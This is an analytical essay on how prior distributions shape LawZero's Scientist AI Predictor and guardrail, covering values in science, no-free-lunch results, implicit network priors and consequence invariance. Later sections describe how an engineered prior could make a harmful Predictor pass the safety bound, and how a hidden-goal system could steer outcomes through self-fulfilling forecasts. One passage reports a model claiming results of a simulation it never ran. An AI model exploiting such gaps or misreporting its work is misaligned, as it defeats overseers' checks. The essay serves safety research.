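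A Bayesian can answer that the analysis should include the pathologists' error rates and preserve the uncertainty about doubtful slides. Scientist AI would do this by recording that a particular pathologist reported a tumour, not that the tumour exists. This is a good answer, but it moves the difficulty to the prior over how reliable pathologists are, which may matter a great deal if nobody ever checks the slides by another method.

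Someone also has to decide which records count as facts. The Predictor treats a factual record as certain, so a false one does lasting damage, whereas a true measurement recorded as someone's report only loses some of its weight. This is a reason for Bengio and colleagues' default of treating most sources as reports. The default reflects a judgement about which error is worse, but the judgement needn't be a moral one, because the damage is to accuracy.

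Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg argued in 2018 that values can enter through scientists' priorities. When scientists build a large model, they work hardest on the features that they or their funders care about. If the model later stands in for background knowledge in a Bayesian calculation, those priorities affect the probabilities, and correcting for them is often not feasible. The same can happen with a Predictor that has limited computing power, because its designers decide which queries get the most training. If they concentrate on drugs for rich countries, the answers about other drugs will be further from the posterior. That error doesn't come from the prior, and more computing power would reduce it.

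Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's argument by applying it to scientists who must communicate their results in a prescribed form. If an adviser may only say "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", she has to decide which way to round, and the harm of misleading people is relevant to that decision. A Predictor that returns a number with many digits mostly avoids this problem, but one that rounded to whole percentages would report a 0.3% chance of catastrophe as zero.

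Matthew Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that philosophers who specialise in science and values have nearly reached a consensus that science can't and shouldn't be free of values. However, *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defence of Jeffrey. The strongest part of Jeffrey's reply still holds for a Predictor, because people can keep the threshold for action separate from the probability. The need to choose a prior refutes only the more ambitious claim that reporting probabilities leaves the scientist or designer with nothing to decide.

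### No free lunch

More recently, in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Ravit Dotan (2020) uses a "no-free-lunch" theorem about machine learning to argue that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing theories.

The simplest version of the theorem can be proved by counting alone. Suppose a drug has helped ten patients out of ten, and a learning method has to predict what happens to the eleventh. Eleven patients can produce 2^11, or 2,048, records of success and failure. Two of these begin with ten successes, one ending in success and the other in failure. If all the records are equally probable, a method that predicts success will be right half the time, as will one that predicts failure. The same holds for every method, so on average none is better than any other.

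Dotan concludes that accuracy alone can't favour one theory over another unless we make assumptions about the problem, and that preferring simpler theories because they are more likely to be accurate would require the same assumptions. Dotan therefore sees non-epistemic values as the natural candidates for guiding the choice.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), object that such theorems treat a learning method as something that takes only data. Many standard methods also take a model, which represents an assumption about the problem, just as Bayes' rule takes a prior. We can't show that a prior suits every possible world, but we can show that a method performs well relative to any model we give it. The bound on log loss is a guarantee of this kind, because it holds for each theory in proportion to that theory's prior.

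The counting version also makes the strong assumption that we can learn nothing about future patients from past ones, because it gives all 2,048 records the same probability. Sterkenburg calls this question-begging in *Values in Machine Learning*, since it assumes a world in which nobody can learn. But other versions of the theorem don't need this assumption. They show that for every method there is some possible source of data on which the method does badly, which is enough for Dotan's first conclusion.

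Simplicity does have a role in these relative guarantees, which Sterkenburg analyses in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). Suppose we test a fixed list of N prediction rules on n independent cases. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule's measured error rate will be within

√( ln(40N) / 2n )

of its true error rate. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 rules, this margin is about 7 percentage points, so the rule that does best in the test will be close to the best on the list. With 2^1000 rules the margin is 59 points, which guarantees almost nothing. A short list is better in this sense, and the reason is purely about accuracy. But the formula contains only the number of rules. A list of 1,000 bizarre rules gets the same margin as a list of 1,000 natural ones, so the theorem gives us a reason to commit ourselves to a short list and no reason to think that the truth is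 on it.

### From assumption to value

Even if every method needs assumptions, an assumption isn't automatically a value. Sterkenburg gives the example of a chemist who finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples do. The chemist relies on the principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. This is a belief about crystals that could be false, and a chemist who learned of an exception would give it up. Such a finding would not refute a moral commitment, such as a commitment to protecting patients.

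The ten-bit penalty for a concealed motive is harder to classify. We could treat it as a belief about how often people in the head of research's position lie, in which case known cases of fraud would be evidence for or against it. But a designer who keeps the penalty because the code is short, regardless of that evidence, is using it as a convention rather than as a belief about people. That convention might be convenient or unwise.

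Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that we can't separate epistemic from non-epistemic values cleanly enough for this defence to work. All induction relies on assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply, and we have to justify our choice of them. One of her examples is a sleeping drug that regulators approved although the trials had ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. A model with one dose for everybody is simpler, but in Johnson's view that simplicity depends on treating the male body as the standard.

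A description-length prior could reproduce this mistake. Suppose that including a separate dose for women adds ten bits to a theory's description, so the theory that they need one starts at odds of 1,024 to 1 against. If the trial includes only men, the two theories predict the same results and the odds don't change. If it includes women, and each woman provides half a bit of evidence, about 20 women will bring the odds to even. The harm comes from combining a preference for simplicity with a decision about whom to study, so a designer who looked only at the formula for the prior would not see it.

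Helen Longino argued that if accepted theories overlook women, Kuhn's criterion of consistency with accepted theories will preserve the oversight. The same concern applies to Bengio's 2024 suggestion that theories already in an encyclopedia should have short descriptions, because such a prior favours what experts already believe, including their omissions.

These examples do not necessarily show that the preference for simplicity is a political judgement. Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinctions between the ways values can relate to a choice. A value can cause the choice, the choice can affect things that people value, and a value can be a reason that motivates or justifies the choice. Motivation and justification can differ. For example, a politician who owns nursing homes might vote for better care of the elderly to make money, although the needs of the elderly would justify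 the vote. The one-dose model clearly affected women's health, which people value, but the statisticians may have chosen it because they believed it was accurate. We can blame them for not checking that belief without concluding that it was a value.

Johnson's deeper argument is that justification has to stop somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg replies that if nothing epistemic ultimately justifies induction, nothing moral does either, because otherwise ethics would have solved the problem of induction, which has been open since David Hume. Sterkenburg also replies that running out of reasons is different from deciding to stop, so Johnson's argument assumes that someone actively decides. That assumption is doubtful for most people's everyday beliefs, but much more plausible for Scientist AI, whose designers have to write the prior down.

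Johnson also considers applying the ideal of value-free inference only to the step that updates probabilities on fixed evidence. She allows that the ideal might hold there, but thinks machine learning confined to this step would have very limited uses. LawZero's design limits the Predictor to roughly this step and leaves the remaining decisions to people and the guardrail.

Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that learning methods are free of values. Statisticians often pick a prior because it makes the calculation feasible, and they assume symmetries partly because a problem would otherwise be too complicated. These considerations are non-epistemic, because an assumption's convenience is not evidence that it is true, but they are also very different from judgements about whose interests matter. He adds that no prior is neutral in the sense of making no assumptions. Bengio and colleagues call their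 prior "epistemically neutral", which is defensible only in the narrower sense that its designers ignore the effects of the resulting predictions.

### Priors from attitudes to risk

Some philosophers derive a prior from an attitude to being wrong. Before seeing evidence, a forecaster can't choose the prior with the best expected score, because calculating an expected score requires a prior. So she needs a rule for deciding without probabilities.

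Richard Pettigrew's approach, which he set out in a 2022 book, uses a rule that gives one weight to the best case and another to the worst. Suppose the forecaster uses the quadratic score and considers a prior q of at least 50% that a drug works. Her penalty is (1 − q)² in the best case, where it does work, and q² in the worst. If the best case has weight λ, she minimises

λ(1 − q)² + (1 − λ)q²

This expression is also the expected penalty of someone who believes that the drug works with probability λ, so when λ is above one half, the minimum is at q = λ. When λ is one half or less, her best choice is q = 50%. A forecaster who gives the best case a weight of 0.7 therefore chooses a prior of 70%, although by symmetry a prior of 30% is equally good for her.

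With the earlier reporting rates of 80% and 20%, the company's favourable report raises a prior of 70% to 90% and a prior of 30% to 63%. A cautious forecaster, who started from 50%, is now at 80%. All three forecasters have the same evidence and care only about accuracy, but they differ in how much they will risk being far from the truth for a chance of being close to it.

That attitude is an epistemic value, and by itself it doesn't favour either answer about the drug. If a designer chooses 30% over 70% because false hope would harm patients, the moral judgement is in that choice.

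Boris Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* connects such attitudes to scoring rules. Under the quadratic score, someone who assigns probability q to the drug working expects a penalty of q(1 − q). This expected penalty is largest at 50%, where the actual penalty is the same whether or not the drug works. Babic measures the riskiness of a belief by turning this curve upside down, so the least risky prior under the quadratic score is 50%, which is also what the old advice to treat the possibilities equally recommends.

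A different proper scoring rule can give a different answer. Suppose the designers care more about decisions with low thresholds, such as evacuating a building on a small chance of fire, and weight each threshold t in proportion to 1 − t. The expected penalty is then proportional to q/3 − q²/2 + q³/6, which peaks at q ≈ 42%. Once the prior is fixed, every proper scoring rule has the same best answer, but if a designer derives the prior from the scoring rule, differences between the rules affect the answer again.

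Jeffrey criticised a closely related method in 1956. The statistician Abraham Wald had recommended choosing the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, this amounts to using the prior that is least favourable to the person choosing. Two people who fear different things would then start with different beliefs about the same world. Jeffrey objected that such rules presuppose a Nature with "great sensitivity" to human likes and dislikes. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes sensible, but wanted an account of when.

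### Formulas that promise to remove the choice

If a formula could produce the prior from the problem alone, nobody would have to choose one. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we know of no reason to favour one. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows what is wrong with this principle. He asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

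Take a circle of radius 1. A chord is longer than the triangle's side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways to be indifferent:

- Choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle. If one end is at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.
- Choose a direction, and then choose the chord's distance from the centre at random between 0 and 1. The distance has to be below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
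- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It has to lie in an inner circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that the problem has a single answer if we imagine somebody throwing straws from a distance. The thrower can't aim precisely enough for the result to depend on the circle's exact size or position, and only the second method meets that condition. This is a good solution for straws, but it adds a fact about how the chords arise, and the principle of indifference was supposed to work without such facts.

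The same ambiguity affects the numbers a guardrail would use. Suppose all we know about a kind of accident is that its yearly probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. If we spread the prior evenly over the probability itself, there is a 90% chance that the yearly probability is above 1 in 1,000. If we spread it evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance is 33%. Two statisticians with no stake in the outcome could choose different priors here, and years without an accident would give them little evidence for one over the other.

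Jaynes also promoted the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what we know. If we know the average result of many rolls of a die, it gives a definite probability for each face. Without such information it reduces to indifference, so the result depends on how we list the possibilities. The prior probability that the drug works is 1/2 if we list "works" and "doesn't work", but 2/3 if we list "works well", "works slightly" and "doesn't work". If both kinds of working drug lead to favourable reports 80% of the time, the company's report raises the first prior to 80% and the second to 89%.

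Harold Jeffreys found a formula for priors that doesn't depend on the choice of units or scale. His prior for an unknown quantity θ is proportional to √I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data from an experiment distinguish θ from nearby values. If one statistician works with θ and another with its logarithm, the formula gives both the same beliefs.

The drawback is that the prior now depends on the experiment's design. Suppose two teams each treat ten patients, and only the last one recovers. The first team had planned to treat exactly ten patients, and the second had planned to stop at the first recovery. For the first team, Jeffreys's prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), and its estimate of the recovery rate is 13.6%. For the second team, the prior is proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), and the estimate is 9.5%. A third team with the same results that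 spread its prior evenly over all rates would get 16.7%. The estimates differ even though all three teams had the same results and the first two used the same rule to choose their priors. With 100 recoveries among 1,000 patients, all three estimates would be within a tenth of a percentage point of 10%.

These formulas are useful for estimating a rate, because people usually agree on what the rate is and can collect more data. They are harder to apply to Scientist AI's theories. An even prior over infinitely many programs is impossible, since equal shares above zero would add up to more than one. If "she believed the report" and "she knew it was false" get equal probability, there is a 50% chance that the head of research knew. If we add "she suspected it was false and avoided finding out", the chance that she knew falls to a third. The law may treat that third possibility as almost as bad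 as knowing, or as much less serious, so even the decision to list it separately may depend on what people want the answer for.

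## Which prior would a trained network have in practice?

Even if a laboratory settles these questions and writes down a prior, the network it trains could still answer as if it had started from a different prior.

The written prior affects the network through its training target, which is the prior times the likelihood. But training can compare the network with its target on only a tiny share of the queries people might ask. The network answers the others by generalising, and how it generalises depends on its architecture, its initial random weights, the training algorithm and the data. Together these act as a second, unwritten prior. Limited computing power can also distort the target.

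### A prior in the random weights

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured an implicit prior in small networks that read seven bits and answer yes or no. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so there are 2^128 possible rules. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times, without any training, and counted how often each rule appeared. Simple rules, meaning those whose list of 128 answers compresses well, appeared far more often than complex ones.

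They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. There are 2^64 rules that fit the training half perfectly, so the training data don't determine the correct outputs for the other half. A learner that picked among those rules at random did no better than chance. The networks did much better than chance when the true rule was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

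With one type of artificial neuron, this preference for simple rules was weaker when the random starting weights were more widely spread. Even at the widest spread, the simplest rules were each about 10^25 times as probable as the average rule, but complex rules are so numerous that they were still more probable in total. The number of rules doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each rule halves with each bit, every level of complexity has the same total probability, which is roughly what happened at the narrowest spread. If it shrinks only by a factor of √2 per bit, the rules that are 20 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as probable as the simpler ones.

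Networks that started from widely spread weights generalised much worse on simple rules, and the same pattern appeared with handwritten digits and small photographs. With another common type of neuron, the initial spread made almost no difference. Engineers usually choose this spread to make training run smoothly, and few would think of it as choosing a prior.

The training algorithm seems to have added little in these experiments, since multiplying the measured prior by the likelihood predicted fairly well how complex the trained networks' rules would be. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, also attribute good generalisation mostly to architecture, because networks can generalise well even when engineers replace the usual training algorithm. But Mingard and colleagues suspect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4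 comes from biases that the training algorithm introduces. If so, we can learn less about the largest models from measurements on untrained networks.

### What counts as simple to a network

Goldblum and colleagues found a similar bias towards simplicity in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose. An earlier model, GPT-2, gave repetitive sequences higher probability even with random weights, and training on text strengthened this bias. The bias therefore comes from both the architecture and the data.

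This looks a lot like a description-length prior, and it is useful well beyond the tasks engineers had in mind. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, and networks designed for images still learned to classify them well.

A trained network's prior only loosely matches program length, though. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation on each input, so it can't run many algorithms that are short to write down but take many steps. Goldblum and colleagues point to simple problems with a recursive structure, on which transformers learn shortcuts that generalise badly. A prior over programs would favour the short recursive algorithm, which the network can't run.

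*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* also discusses shortcuts. It recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features of the training data. One remedy it tests is to train a small network first and treat whatever that network learns easily as a possible shortcut. The misreading discussed earlier, taking "the drug works" to mean that doctors believe it works, could be a shortcut of this kind.

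Even where a preference for simplicity helps, another criterion may help more. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) compares minimum description length with weakness, under which the best hypothesis is the one that rules out the least while still fitting the examples. "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, because it rules out nearly everything that could happen.

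Bennett's test used binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight bits, four for the input and four for the result, and there were 16 strings for each operation. A program was given some of the strings, chose one rule by each criterion, and used each rule to fill in a missing bit in each of the 16. The table shows the share of trials in which it got every string right.

| Operation | Strings seen | Weakest rule | Shortest rule |
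|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. The smallest ratio is well within the margin of error, and the largest compares two very low success rates, but the advantage with 14 strings is clear for both operations. Bennett also proves that weakness is the best criterion if all tasks are equally probable, but that assumption is itself a prior, and a designer could dispute it as easily as a preference for short programs. Both criteria also depend on the vocabulary the program uses to write its rules. The experiment involved no neural networks, so it doesn't show which criterion a trained network comes closer to. But it does undermine the inference that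 the shortest hypothesis must be the best choice just because simplicity helps.

### Computing power as a hidden prior

Limited computing power counts against theories that take a lot of computation to use, as in the earlier example of quantum physics and chemistry. Bengio and colleagues say this is because such theories often give a high probability to only a few detailed patterns of data, which a network may fail to find.

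Unlike a length penalty, which is fixed, a penalty of this kind can grow as more data arrive. Suppose theory A is that the head of research believed the false report, and theory B is that she knew it was false. No document should favour either theory. But suppose it is hard to work out how someone hiding a lie would write, and the network underestimates the probability of each document under B by 5%. After 100 documents, these errors multiply the odds in favour of A by 1/0.95^100, or about 170. A laboratory that gave A a prior of 20% should still get 20%, but its network would give 98%. After 1,000 documents the error amounts to 74 bits, far more than a ten-bit penalty for a concealed motive.

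The training loss might not reveal the problem. Bengio and colleagues say the network may have to supply the likelihoods used in its own target, in which case the target would contain the same error.

They also link this handicap to their argument that training will disfavour theories with a hidden agenda. The handicap would be welcome if it kept the system from inventing conspiracies, but some people do conceal what they know, and a guardrail will underestimate how likely this is if concealment takes a lot of computation to model. More computing power should reduce the error, so whoever decides how much to use also decides how strong this part of the prior is.

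### Theories that nobody proposes

A theory can have a reasonably high prior in principle and still never enter the calculation. In the 2026 design, the Explainer component generates statements that might help answer a query. The Predictor estimates how probable they are, and the system can average over several sets of these statements. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, because averaging over every possible statement is impossible.

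Suppose the system draws 20 explanations for each query, and an explanation involving a hidden fault should have a probability of 1%. Even if the Explainer proposes explanations as often as it should, the fault will be missing from 82% of answers. The Predictor's quick judgement might still account for the fault, but the explicit reasoning would leave it out. Drawing more explanations won't help if the Explainer has never learned to suggest faults of that kind.

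The design requires the system to consider whether a reported claim is true, so it will always consider whether a drug works when a company has said that it does. But the design doesn't require it to consider whether the head of research suspected the truth and avoided finding out, unless somebody has alleged this.

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system be given all existing scientific theories, but this would help only with explanations already written down. They also suggested that language models may be good at generating hypotheses, since people often write about causes and explanations. A language model used this way would introduce its own tendency to generate some explanations more readily than others.

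### Starting from a language model

Bengio and colleagues rule out building the Predictor itself from a pre-trained language model, because the Predictor should be uncertain or decline to answer when little evidence ties a statement to its intended meaning. They accept that experiments with a pre-trained model, retrained on their kind of data and objective, could provide evidence about the approach. Such experiments would be useful, but success would not show how much of the network's behaviour came from the new objective and how much from its pre-training.

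Researchers have started to measure language models' priors. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave small versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Random letters contain no evidence about the shift, so the answers should reproduce the prior. A model with no preference would give each shift a probability of about 4%. All three models tested clearly favoured some shifts over others, and their preferences differed.

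Cheng and colleagues developed the method to study stereotypes, such as whether a model assumes that an unidentified person is a man or a woman. A prior absorbed from text can therefore include social assumptions that no designer would write into a formula. The researchers treat their prior as a summary of a model's behaviour and don't assume the model follows Bayes' rule internally.

Some language models may not have a single prior. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked nine models from three families for explicit probabilities about choices of travel, restaurants and products. The results cast doubt on the common assumption that researchers can extract one fixed prior from every language model.

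There is also a mathematical test of whether a network follows Bayes' rule. A forecaster who follows the rule can't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she now gives an event 60%, and the next observation will move her to either 70% or 50%, she must think the two moves equally likely. Otherwise she should already have changed her forecast. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models failed this test on simple artificial data. When the order of the data doesn't matter, no prior could produce forecasts that fail it by Bayes' rule.

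### Can a network apply the prior it is given?

Changing what the network learns from gives a more hopeful result. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights over five rounds. In each round the model recommends one of three flights, then learns which the user preferred. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

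Two of the models started from the same language model and were trained the same way, except that the first learned from the user's true choices and the second from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong. The second model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the first 69%, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers also estimated each model's beliefs from its internal activity. The second model's beliefs were closer to the assistant's, and transferring them into the first model closed part of the gap.

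This supports the idea of training towards a posterior instead of answers. But the assistant considered at most 625 possible sets of preferences, so a computer could calculate the posterior exactly and use it to produce training examples. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for Scientist AI's causal models.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can update correctly without special training. The researchers first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent. Someone who gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, for example, should be willing to pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, the answers were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and type of error. When they asked within a single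 conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for a version of Gemma 4.

The difference matters for Scientist AI because its Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it would have to be consistent in the harder setting. Only the complete posterior has a training loss of zero, so fully minimising the loss would require this consistency, but a network with a loss above zero could still contradict itself.

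The main test used invented worlds called ProteinWorld, where models had to identify which of eight made-up classes a protein belonged to. Filbry and colleagues supplied the prior, the likelihoods and the results of up to six experiments, so the models' answers could be compared with the exact posterior. Models that had to respond immediately ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the correct class than an ideal Bayesian agent. Models that could reason first came close to the exact posterior.

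In a harder version, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but without tools it sometimes reported results from a simulation it had never run. When it could write and run code, it performed about as well as the ideal agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already well behind the strongest models when the study appeared, so the arithmetic of Bayes' rule is probably no longer the main obstacle. But the researchers gave the models a prior with eight entries, so we can't infer from the result what prior the models would have used otherwise.

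In 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored neural-network methods for this kind of inference at the scale of leading AI systems. They pointed to smaller work, including language models trained to sample chains of reasoning in proportion to a posterior. The flight and protein experiments add evidence from small, fully specified problems. The 2026 paper argues that a Predictor could keep the predictive ability of today's language models, but Bengio and colleagues had not verified that current training methods achieve this. They also left it to future work to measure the error from limited computing power.

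One way developers could start measuring a trained network's prior is to use small invented worlds. They could train a network on thousands of worlds drawn from a stated prior, leave that prior out of the prompt, and compare the network's answers in new worlds with the exact posterior. If the network consistently favoured some theories more than the stated prior justifies, they would have found an unstated part of its prior.

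## Can a prior favour some outcomes without stating a goal?

Suppose the trained network reproduces exactly the prior its developers wrote down. A rule such as "halve the probability for each extra bit" doesn't mention any desired outcome. But people and guardrails will act on the resulting predictions, so the prior can still make some outcomes more likely. The safety argument for Scientist AI therefore requires the prior to be neutral.

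### What the safety argument needs from the prior

In a remark on neutrality, Bengio and colleagues describe Bayesian updating as blind to consequences, because a theory's weight does not depend on whether the resulting Predictor would do good or harm. They also conjecture that under a broad prior, few causal models will contain the coordinated mechanisms needed for a complicated harmful plan.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

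P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R should be small. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each user. If any given error occurred in 1% of Predictors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is made up and that the theorem does not assume independence.

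The full safety case has four parts: the theorem, a small R, training that gets no signal from the consequences of the Predictor's answers, and a prior and dataset that serve as purely epistemic inputs. The last part does not appear in the inequality, which could hold even with a rigged prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could engineer the prior or the data collection so that the posterior steers deployment towards harm, and they list this among the problems their paper does not settle.

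An engineered prior would make the chatbot calculation irrelevant. The 10,000 wrong approvals are improbable as independent errors, but if the prior makes those replies look safe, approving them is correct according to the posterior. Training would then push the network towards approving all 10,000 at once.

The theorem would not detect this, because it measures danger with the posterior Pₙ itself. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm under Pₙ by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Suppose that theory M has a probability of 5%, and that releasing answers on some subject will cause a disaster if M is true. If the risk of disaster without any answers is 0.01%, releasing them raises the log-odds of disaster by about 6.3. With a limit of 1, a Predictor whose guardrail lets those answers through is dangerous.

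Suppose somebody adds ten bits to the description of M. If no data bear on M, its probability falls from 5% to about 0.005%, and the calculated increase in log-odds shrinks to about 0.4. The same Predictor now counts as safe, although nothing in the world has changed. Evidence against the engineered prior might eventually arrive, but that evidence could be the disaster itself.

Bengio and colleagues think that selecting data for such a purpose would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Engineering the prior looks easier, at least for someone who controls how theories are written down, because ten bits are a very small part of a description of the world. An honest designer could make the same error without noticing. The conjecture that harmful plans need rare machinery is reassuring about what a randomly chosen Predictor will do. But if such machinery exists somewhere in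 the world, a prior that makes it improbable will also make the guardrail slower to detect it.

### Relabelling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate disinterest with gravity, which pulls an apple down regardless of the moral character of the person asleep under the tree. They want training to be disinterested too, so that no update to the network depends on anyone's preferences about what its predictions cause. They call this consequence invariance.

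The 2026 paper turns the idea into a mathematical condition. Suppose a fair lottery will decide whether a new scanner goes to North Hospital or South Hospital. We swap every possible future in which North wins with a matching future in which South wins, keeping the past and the prior probability of everything we swap the same. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no such swap changes its answers. Here, it must give North and South the same probability of winning. If it gave North 60%, the extra 10 points would have to come from something other than the past and the prior.

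An objective that rewarded the Predictor for helping North would fail the test, because exchanging the two futures would change the Predictor's score. An objective can pass if it only penalises distance from the posterior. It may penalise the Predictor for misjudging North's chances, but not for how its answer affects those chances.

The posterior itself always passes, and the proof is short. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. For a statement y and a context x,

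Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

The middle step works because the data belong to the past, so σ doesn't alter them, and because σ preserves the prior probability of every event.

The second reason also limits what the condition can guarantee. If the prior gave North a 60% chance of winning, victory for North and victory for South would have different probabilities, so no permitted relabelling could exchange them. The condition would then no longer require equal treatment. Bengio and colleagues concede that it provides "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior".

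The condition is never completely empty. The models represent chance by random bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so relabelling future bits is always allowed. A description-length prior is expected to add further symmetries. But the condition doesn't constrain a future that the past already determines, and it can't detect an unfair difference that the prior itself introduced.

### A walk that follows its forecasts

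Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what the condition rules out. A number z starts at some integer and moves one step right or left at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the step will be to the right. Forecasts from 25% to 75% are self-fulfilling, so if the system publishes 60%, the chance of a step right becomes 60%. If it publishes a forecast below 25% or above 75%, the actual chance is 25% or 75%, respectively. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore accurate, and the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

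A system with a hidden goal could exploit this freedom. To bring z to 5, it would forecast 75% whenever z was below 5 and 25% whenever z was above 5. In the long run, z would be within two steps of 5 about 93% of the time. If the system always forecast 50% and z started at 0, the chance of finding z that close to 5 after 10,000 steps would be only about 2%.

The relevant relabelling is a reflection about 0, which swaps right with left and each position z with −z. A consequence-invariant Predictor's forecast of a step right at 3 must therefore equal its forecast of a step left at −3, so its forecasts of a step right at 3 and at −3 must add up to 100%.

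| Effect of the forecasts | Step right at −3 | Step right at 3 | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards 5 | 75% | 75% | 150% | No |
| Pull towards 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | 25% | 75% | 100% | Yes |

The symmetry rules out the pull towards 5 but not the pull towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. The last row shows why it could matter. If z were a reactor's temperature relative to its normal level, and both extremes were harmful, a Predictor could drive the temperature to an extreme without breaking the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the system's queries, which they don't analyse.

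The example also depends on an assumption about the prior. The model of the world includes variables for the forecasts that the system will publish, and the prior must assign a probability to each possible set of forecasts. Bengio and colleagues make them all equally probable, so reflection exchanges each set with another of the same probability. If forecasts that favour the right were instead twice as probable as those that favour the left, reflection would change the prior probabilities and would no longer be a permitted relabelling, so the argument against the pull towards 5 would fail.

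A footnote gives an extreme example, in which the prior assigns probability 1 to the system publishing one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts. Those forecasts are then true, so they are also the posterior, and the posterior is always consequence-invariant. If those forecasts pull z towards 5, the steering system passes the test. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior.

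Two features of the design make this less alarming. The Predictor has to answer questions like "what would the probability be if you published q?", and for this walk the answer is q for any q from 25% to 75%, regardless of how likely the prior makes each forecast. The code around the Predictor then chooses among the self-fulfilling forecasts, and it must use explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would let that code prefer the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast about the future, which here would presumably be 50%.

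A second version of the walk doesn't need the assumption about forecasts. The positions form a ring, and chance picks the starting point. The relabelling now has to change only the random bits that set the start, so it is allowed under any prior over forecasts. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't treat one position differently from another, and therefore can't steer towards any of them. Symmetry gives strong protection when chance makes the outcomes interchangeable, but safe and harmful outcomes rarely are, so it applies to few of the questions a guardrail has to answer.

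### Is an uneven prior a preference?

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a goal-directed system's preference for one outcome as breaking "an a priori symmetry", but didn't specify which symmetries hold a priori. Under the 2026 condition, they are the ones that leave the prior unchanged. A prior therefore can't break these symmetries, because it determines which symmetries hold a priori. A system could be certain from the outset that North Hospital will win the lottery and still count as having no preference between the hospitals.

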